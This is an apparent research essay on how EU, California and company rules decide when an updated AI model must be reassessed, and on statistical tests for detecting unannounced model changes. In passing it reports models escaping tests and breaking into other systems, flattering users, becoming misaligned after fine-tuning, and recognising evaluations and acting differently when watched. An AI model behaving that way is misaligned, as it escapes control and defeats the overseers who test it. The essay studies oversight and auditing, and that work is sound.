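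If the newer model qualifies for a risk, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-month updates. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a fully assessed model, but it is riskier for a retrained version. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Llama model on bad answers, it behaved much worse, while its score on ordinary ability tests fell slightly. Comparing abilities alone would have suggested that the new version was no more dangerous. The third condition covers tendencies, but only known differences count, so a developer that looks less carefully will find it easier to claim the exemption.

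The rule for older reference models is also lenient, because a developer could compare a 2026 version with a model from early 2025 that never had a full assessment under the Code. This will matter less as companies retire their older models.

### The yearly check on the framework

Trigger points can go out of date. Measure 1.3 requires a developer to review its whole framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model. The developer must review it sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially weakened the framework or the developer's compliance with it. Examples include a new way of developing models, a serious incident and a safeguard that has stopped working well.

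When reviewing its framework, the developer must consider whether its procedures suit the models it expects to build over the next 12 months. It must also record each time it broke its own rules since the last review, and why. It then sends any updated framework to the AI Office. If its tests had missed a harmful update, the developer could use this review to add a trigger point that would have caught it.

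### The five example changes under the Code

The model in the five examples falls under the rules for systemic risk. Suppose its developer has signed the Code.

The later checkpoint is the same model, even though the extra training uses 10^25 FLOP, enough for a new model to be presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer would probably run lighter tests on it, since training compute and stage of development are both natural triggers for such tests. The developer would need to do a full assessment before release only if the checkpoint's abilities or tendencies had changed enough to undermine the last Model Report.

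The insurer's fine-tune falls under the separate rule for other companies. It could still matter to the original developer, because an incident involving the insurer's version might show that the developer's safeguards do not survive fine-tuning.

There is more reason to fully assess the reinforcement-learning stage than the later checkpoint, although it uses a fifth as much compute. Further post-training is one of the Code's examples of how a model can change materially, and rewarding answers that users like could make the model more manipulative. The developer could test for this with a few hundred questions before deciding whether to run a full assessment.

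The prompt edit is a less clear case. The Code applies to models, not to the systems around them, but the developer must include the system prompt in its Model Report and consider the surrounding software when assessing risk. A prompt that makes the model share its political opinions with millions of people might increase the risk of manipulation, especially if the opinions all favour one side. If the developer judged the effect to be immaterial, it could wait to include the new prompt in its next regular report. The treatment of prompt edits matters for xAI, which signed the Code's safety chapter weeks after its own edits had made Grok praise Hitler.

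A successor trained from scratch is a new model, even if it keeps the old name, and needs a full assessment and a report before release. The developer could use the lighter treatment if the successor were no more capable than its predecessor, but few developers would train a successor without aiming to make it more capable.

### Triggers in companies' own policies

Several developers had set their own triggers for reassessment before the Code existed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its October 2024 version, required a comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra compute, so a developer that doubled both its compute and its training efficiency would reach the threshold. Anthropic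 used calendar time for fine-tuning because it had no good measure of how much fine-tuning improved a model.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with multiples of effective compute, and all three companies later moved away from them:

| Company | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning (October 2024) | A risk report every three to six months, plus a discussion of any significantly more capable model released in between (February 2026) |
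| OpenAI | More than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (December 2023) | New frontier models, updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in ability, and major changes in deployment (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning (May 2024) | The first release of a frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance (September 2025) |

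The early triggers were precise but missed many changes. The later checkpoint in the examples would multiply compute by only 1.05, and the reinforcement-learning stage by 1.01, unless the developer also counted the resulting gain in ability. The fine-tunes that caused emergent misalignment would have produced no noticeable increase.

The later triggers depend more on judgement. They can cover a small update with a large effect, but only if the developer notices the effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has this problem, because a company can discover an unexpected gain only if it tests updates that it expects to have little effect. The framework is strong on deployment because it covers decisions that can change the risk without changing the model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights.

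All these policies focus on severe dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. They would probably not have required a full assessment of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering without making it much more capable. The Code covers more kinds of risk, and its triggers include changes in a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

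### Calendar triggers when progress speeds up

A trigger based on dates limits the time between reviews but not how much a model can change in that time. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data.

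At that speed, models improve as much in six months as they previously did in a year. Anthropic's old six-month rule and the Code's six-month update both date from the slower period. To keep the amount of improvement between reviews constant, a developer would have to halve the interval to three months. Anthropic's current range of three to six months allows this but does not require it.

METR's estimate is for one company and one kind of task, and it covers all sources of progress, including new models as well as updates to old ones, so it is a weak guide to how fast a particular released model changes. The Code also treats scheduled reassessments only as a backstop, since a material change should trigger one at any time. Whether developers recognise such changes matters more as models improve faster.

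Dates are still easier for outsiders to check, because anyone who knows when the last report was due can see that it is late, while only someone with access to the models can tell whether effective compute has quadrupled. A sensible rule would keep fixed dates but shorten the interval between them when progress speeds up. The yearly framework review would be a good time to adjust the interval, although a year is a long time to wait if the pace has already doubled.

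### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, test models and order a provider to reduce risks, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict or recall a model and can fine a provider for misleading answers. A regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings followed on 10 August, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

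The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers could be especially useful for re-review, because employees may be the only people who know their company skipped an assessment.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. It left out some providers because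 it was already in close contact with them.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents that summer in which their models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Uuk, it asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices as a result. A serious incident is one of the Code's grounds for a new assessment. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

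Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. On 6 December 2026, the Commission's public position was that it had only requested information and was studying the replies. It does not appear to have accused any company of failing to reassess an updated model.

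The Act may not cover the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. The same-model rule could help the Commission if a company was testing a new version of a model that it already sold. The version would count as part of the model on the market, so the company would find it harder to call the test research on an unreleased model. This argument would not work for a new model with its own pre-training run.

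### Developers as judges of their own updates

Developers have a reason to choose trigger points that rarely require a full assessment, since each assessment can delay a release by weeks while competitors go ahead. The word "materially" gives them room to avoid one, and if a developer decides that a change is immaterial, the AI Office may never learn of the decision. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups similarly complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

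METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggests that this concern is justified. METR concluded that the report understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. This need not have been deliberate, since a company can misjudge its own pace, particularly when that pace is changing.

The best defense of letting developers set their own triggers is that only they see every checkpoint. OpenAI produced many candidate versions for a single GPT-4o update, and a regulator could not follow each one. Outsiders may also lack the access needed for a good test. Højmark and colleagues, for example, had to fine-tune copies of o3's checkpoints to expose the difference between them. A regulator that set one trigger for every company would probably base it on compute, which would miss many of the changes that matter.

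This is a good reason for developers to run the tests and to add trigger points that suit their own methods, but not for them to decide alone what counts as material. METR was able to check Anthropic's account once it had internal data, and the AI Office can demand similar data by law. Signatories must already track their key risk decisions and show that information to the office on request.

The AI Office could therefore set a minimum without choosing every trigger for reassessment. It could require the short behavioural tests suggested earlier for GPT-4o and Grok, have developers log any decision not to reassess, and examine a sample of these decisions. It would have too few staff to examine them all. Agence Europe reported, before the office's new powers took effect, that only 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety. But developers would not know which decisions the office would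 examine, so they would have a reason to take care over each one.

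## California's duty to report on a "substantially modified" frontier model

California also lets developers judge whether an updated model has changed enough to need a new report. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. A developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report does not need prior approval. The law does not define "substantially modified", and critics have already accused developers of updating models without the safety results the critics expected.

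### What the report must contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Each one's report must give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
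- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A "large frontier developer" is one whose annual revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and list other steps it took under its safety framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control.

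A developer can put all this in the system card it would publish anyway. The developer may leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years.

Nothing on the list requires a developer to say what changed. A report on a modified model could repeat most of the previous report with a new release date, and the risk summaries need not compare the two versions. A reader who wants to know whether the update made the model more dangerous would have to find both reports and rely on the developer having run the same tests each time.

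The duty begins only when a developer makes the model available to others for use, modification or copying. Giving it to outside testers or using it in-house doesn't trigger the duty. But large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from in-house use, normally every three months.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a report, making misleading statements about risk, or breaking its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report, but the penalty section does not mention them, so they face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

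### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

Each large developer decides when its own models are "substantially modified enough" to require a report, and its safety framework must describe how it makes that decision. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so no test for substantial modification applies to them.

The legislature could have used the definition in AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to document the data used to train generative AI systems and to do so again after a substantial modification. AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court might look to this definition when interpreting SB 53, but AB 2013 deals with training data rather than catastrophic risk.

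SB 53 also has no obvious process for defining "substantially modified". California's Department of Technology must review the law every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend updates to three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

### How later training counts

SB 53 is more precise about which models count as frontier models. The 10^26 FLOP threshold applies to the total compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications the developer applies". Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is then 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model is now a frontier model and the developer must report when it releases the new version, even if the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

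Once a model has passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, the threshold has no further effect, so the developer could double the training compute without automatically having to issue a new report.

It is less clear which developer must report when one company modifies another's model. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes the phrase "substantially modified" for not specifying who did the modifying. The definition of a frontier developer mostly resolves this, because a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model with a tiny fraction of that is not covered. But if a company that has trained its own frontier model substantially modifies a rival's open frontier model and releases the result, the wording seems to require a report, because the "existing frontier model" doesn't have to be its own.

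### The numbers in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had used numerical thresholds in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California State Assembly's analysis stressed that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

The final version of SB 1047 also had a threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the result would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take its risks into account. Starting in 2027, a state body could have changed the compute threshold.

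For a model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, the threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the one-third the EU chose a year later. But California's threshold was a fixed amount of compute, so it would have been 15% for the 2 × 10^26 FLOP model in the five example changes. Most of the changes that matter would still have fallen below it. A reinforcement-learning stage like R1-Zero's would use 1.9% of a 10^26 FLOP model's compute, about a sixteenth of the SB 1047 threshold.

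Replacing the number with "substantially modified" therefore had advantages. The phrase can cover a change that takes little training but has a large effect, and a developer can't avoid it by splitting a training run in two. It also won't go out of date as training methods become more efficient.

Because SB 53 leaves each company to define "substantially modified", outsiders can't say with confidence whether a model qualifies. With SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, anyone who could estimate a fine-tune's compute could tell whether it was near the line. SB 53 also dropped the rule for companies that modify other people's models. The two bills aren't fully comparable here, since SB 1047's threshold mainly determined who was responsible for a fine-tuned model, whereas SB 53's phrase determines when a developer must report on its own updates.

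SB 53's penalties are also smaller than those in SB 1047. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the fine for a first violation after harm had occurred at 10% of the model's training compute costs, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million in training compute costs, the first fine would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum.

### The tests that developers wrote

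Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in the version published on 17 April, contains an explicit test. Google carries out a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first release of a new frontier model. For a later version, it finds a substantial modification, and repeats the assessment, if two conditions are met:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
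2. Google believes that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

Google checks the first condition after each round of post-training, using the model's size, its origins and general benchmarks. It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so it counts small gains that accumulate across versions. It may run lighter versions of its danger tests to check the second condition.

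This test is better than many companies would write, because it has a fixed baseline and a procedure. Its main weakness is that it concerns abilities, so a change in a model's tendencies, such as being more likely to deceive, would not meet the first condition unless it also showed up as better performance.

The second condition also appears to be new, since Google's September 2025 framework had only the first. The April version's list of changes includes more detail on risk management but not the extra condition. Google may have added the condition to match the EU Code of Practice, which it signed and which uses nearly the same words. Either way, a large jump in performance no longer triggers a new assessment by itself.

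OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under SB 53, but contains no test for "substantially modified". It does describe when OpenAI will update a report, for example after further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities, but that commitment covers models "subject to the EU AI Act". OpenAI could argue that its tests at "trigger points", which may include the release of an updated model, meet California's requirement. The Attorney General could reply that the law requires OpenAI to explain how it decides a report is due, and that a list of occasions when it "may" run tests does not explain this.

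SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so the Attorney General can enforce a precise test written into it. If Google released a much more capable version without checking it, the breach would be fairly easy to show. OpenAI has promised less, so it has fewer commitments it could breach. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, although a framework that is too vague might not meet the law's requirements.

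Anthropic has proposed different wording for a federal law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wanted developers to update system cards for models that were "substantially modified". Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 instead calls for a system card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds "a major new capability", plus a risk report at least every six months. The new phrase is easier to apply to a visible change, such as gaining the ability to control a computer. It would not cover gradual improvements or changes in a model's tendencies, but the regular risk reports could cover those later.

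### Which updates received a report

Many model updates in 2026 came with a full document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) covers what the company calls the next iteration of its Gemini 3 series. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under the company's own framework. OpenAI issued a card for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only a release note for January's change to GPT-5.2 Thinking, which seems reasonable because that change cut the model's reasoning time.

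The clearest dispute about a missing report concerns Google. On 12 February 2026, the company released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing on each question. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contrasts this with Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% and with Google's promise to re-evaluate updates that bring meaningful new capabilities. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro overstates the gain, because the previous Deep Think had already scored about 45%. Even so, most people would see an increase of nearly 40 percentage points as a material improvement.

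Google published no safety results with the upgrade. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said it "seems nuts" if the company had not written a system card, and argued that firms that disclose nothing shouldn't escape scrutiny while those that disclose risks face it. Google gave a statement and later corrected it. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's position was that the upgrade's greater capability did not technically bring it under the framework's requirements.

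One argument for Google's view is that, if Deep Think runs the same weights for longer, Google has changed how people use the model without modifying it. But SB 53 defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which could include the software that manages the extra thinking. The distinction matters little for safety, because someone planning a cyberattack benefits from the better answers either way.

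OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and more expensive companion to GPT-5.4 Thinking, without safety evaluations of its own. The writers appear to have amended the post after a reader's comment, so it is weaker evidence than the Deep Think case. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

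Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) dates the launch of Grok 4.5 to 8 July. Forkast reported that SpaceXAI, the name under which xAI now does business, had released the model with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks. Grok 4.5 does have a model card, which SpaceXAI says is mainly meant to detail the model's capabilities. If the company published the card after the launch, it was late, because SB 53 allows no grace period. The card would also need to include the risk summaries required of a large developer. Forkast later made the same complaint about Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI does not appear to have answered either report. Both models needed a report whether they were new or substantially modified.

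### The first accusation of a violation

The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerned missing safeguards rather than a missing report. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 with a full system card. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the watchdog Midas Project claimed this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

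OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no sign of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and that its framework was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have settled the wording before releasing the model, and Calvin did not find the wording ambiguous.

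The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have announced any case under SB 53.

In this dispute, OpenAI explained an unclear rule in the document that accompanied the release, when it already knew which reading it needed. A developer could do the same with its test for "substantially modified" when an update is disputed, and no independent body can settle the question before the update goes out. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says SB 53 basically requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and communicate honestly about it.

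California could improve this without going back to a compute threshold. It could require each report to name the last fully assessed version, describe what has changed since then and give both versions' results on the same tests. It could also require developers to publish a sentence or two of explanation when they decide an update needs no report. Under that rule, Google would have had to state its reasoning about Deep Think on the day of release instead of after people complained.

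### New York, Colorado and Congress

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended law uses California's trigger, a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which would be well suited to define "substantially modified".

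By contrast, Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, which deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Companies had 90 days after such a change to update their documents. Like the EU AI Act, the law exempted planned changes that resulted from a system learning in use.

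Colorado's definition depends on the harm a change could cause, so it could cover a one-line prompt edit that made a hiring tool mark down applicants for gaps in employment. This approach works because the law addresses one kind of harm. A frontier developer could apply it to a short list of catastrophic risks, which is roughly what Google's second condition does. Colorado postponed its law until June 2026 and appears to have rewritten it before then, so the definition is now more useful as a drafting example than as a rule.

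Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and it is unclear how they would treat an updated version of a model that had already been reviewed. This matters most for the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release, so vague wording could delay urgent repairs.

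### The five example changes under SB 53

The model in the examples took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so it is a frontier model. Suppose a large developer made it and uses a test like Google's.

The later checkpoint would need a report only if it were materially more capable and the gain cast doubt on the last risk assessment. An extra 5% of training compute would probably not do that.

Under SB 53, neither the insurer nor anyone else would have to report on the insurer's version, because the insurer has not trained a frontier model. SB 1047 would not have treated the fine-tune as a new model, since 10^20 FLOP is one 300,000th of that bill's threshold, but the original developer would have kept some responsibility for the result.

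Whether the reinforcement-learning stage counts as a substantial modification depends on the developer's test. A model whose manner has changed on every subject is substantially modified in the ordinary sense, but probably not under a test based on dangerous abilities. The developer could then release it with a short note, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Even if the developer published a report, the required summaries concern catastrophic risks, so they would not have to mention flattery.

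The prompt edit would almost certainly not require a report. Critics could cite the broad definition of a model to argue that instructions are part of the "system", but a preference for stating political opinions creates no catastrophic risk and changes nothing else that the report must contain.

The successor is a new frontier model and needs a full report, whatever its name, unless better methods let the developer train it from scratch with less than 10^26 FLOP. In that case it would not be a frontier model, and the developer could replace the old model with a more capable one without publishing anything under SB 53.

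## Detecting changes that nobody announced

The rules in California and the EU depend largely on developers to report their own changes. Regulators, customers and researchers can usually only send a deployed model questions and compare its answers over time. With the right statistics, this method can detect even small changes cheaply, but it is much less useful for finding out what changed or whether the model has become more dangerous.

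### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first edition, they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

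But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test on 500 composite numbers, which are not prime. The March version called nearly all of them prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. Further training had changed GPT-4's guess, and the critics saw no evidence that it had lost an ability.

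Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. On this larger set, accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one, about the same as random guessing. The March version probably did better on this set than in the critics' test because the composites were easier. The critics had left out numbers with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in that range, and the March version could recognise an even number or a multiple of five.

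GPT-4 had also stopped giving step-by-step reasoning when the prompt asked for it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. This change could break a customer's software even if the model's abilities were intact, so a re-review trigger based on behaviour should count it. A regulator concerned about abilities would need to ask the same question in several ways before drawing a conclusion.

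OpenAI offered the two versions separately, so the researchers knew there was a difference to look for. An auditor looking for an unannounced change doesn't know when it happened or which questions will expose it.

### Comparing samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a test in which the auditor sends the same prompts to a reference and to the service under test, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. The reference can be a copy of an open model on the auditor's own computer, or the same service at an earlier date. The test doesn't depend on whether the answers are right or wrong.

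The test measures the distance between the two samples:

distance = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the service, and E means the average over all pairs. k counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 10. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 20, or 4. If the same model had written all the answers, the distance would be close to zero.

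To test whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the auditor can split all the answers randomly into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits produce a distance of 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models that they had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a real difference about three times in four. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. The examples were computer code, but the test detected the change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the subject of the new training.

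In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial services, from nine companies, that offered four of Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, even though the team allowed for two common levels of numerical precision. One service's answers differed from the real Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5's did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed alterations that could affect the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team published its software and data so that others could repeat the work.

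### Tracking probabilities

Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to make a far cheaper test. They sent a service the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and repeated this over time. The numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything, partly because servers process many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore compared averages from two periods:

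S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. A year of hourly checks would cost about $0.14 at the prices the researchers used, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Adapters were harder to detect, because in one small model a single step of adapter training changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

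Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 services from ten providers, some for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected open models, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none in 19 OpenAI services. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nobody has confirmed what happened in these cases, so the count is an estimate.

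Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test prompt and reply with a stored copy of the old response. Varying the prompts would make this harder but would cost more.

### Resellers that substitute a cheaper model

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for companies that resell access to a well-known open model and might secretly use a cheaper one. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts.

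*KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. In trials on 16 services, the method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model was the same.

Honest companies run the same model with different software and settings, which can look like substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that allows for this. In the main trial, the test cleared all 26 honest services, and with a few hundred requests it could detect a service that sent only 10% of its traffic to another model.

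These methods can expose a dishonest reseller because the developer's own service, or its published weights, provides a reference. They help less when the developer of a closed model replaces it, since the official service changes too. The only reference left to an outsider is a set of answers collected before the change. A regulator could cheaply save a few thousand answers on the day it reviews a model.

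### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

A model's answers can change without any change to the model. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the infrastructure that runs it. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The other two interfered with how the software chose each token and could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer.

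According to Anthropic's notices, reproduced by Willison (2025), one fault affected Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) adds that the second fault also affected Opus 3. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went wrong in the worst hour.

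Partial faults like these are hard to detect from outside. If 16% of answers come from a faulty server, the average shifts only 16% as much as it would if all of them did, so a test that compares averages needs roughly 40 times as many answers to detect the shift.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. The company denied this, writing that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted by Willison). Outside tests could not have settled the dispute, because they don't distinguish a software fault from a deliberate change. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose both, since either can spoil a customer's product. A fault doesn't require a full new review, but after repairing it the provider should check that the model's answers match those of the reviewed version.

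### How many answers a test needs

A general test for differences can use any prompts. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular kind of bad answer has become more common needs enough answers to count it. If the rate was p₁ before the change and is p₂ afterwards, the number needed from each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 answers per version. The table shows the result for other rates and the cost of 500-token answers at $12 per million tokens, the output price that Chauvin and colleagues used.

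| Rate before | Rate after | Answers per version | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 | $1 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | $14 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | $140 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 23.5 million | $141,000 |

If a fault is ten times rarer, an auditor needs about ten times as many answers to detect a doubling in its rate. Scoring those answers can cost more than generating them. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was probably common enough to detect with a few hundred answers. No affordable test on random questions would detect a fault that affects one conversation in a million.

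Auditors can reduce these numbers by choosing prompts that tend to provoke the fault. They can also take one very large sample from the reviewed version and reuse the result. If that sample establishes a fault rate of 1% with little uncertainty, they need only about 980 answers from each new version to detect a rise to 2%.

Repeated testing produces false alarms. A regulator that tested an unchanged model every day at the 5% level would get about 18 a year. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this by flagging only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above a service's usual variation, so they must have missed some smaller changes.

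### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment. This figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what the model did.

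Anthropic has published a figure closer to that question. It found that the model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company barely estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

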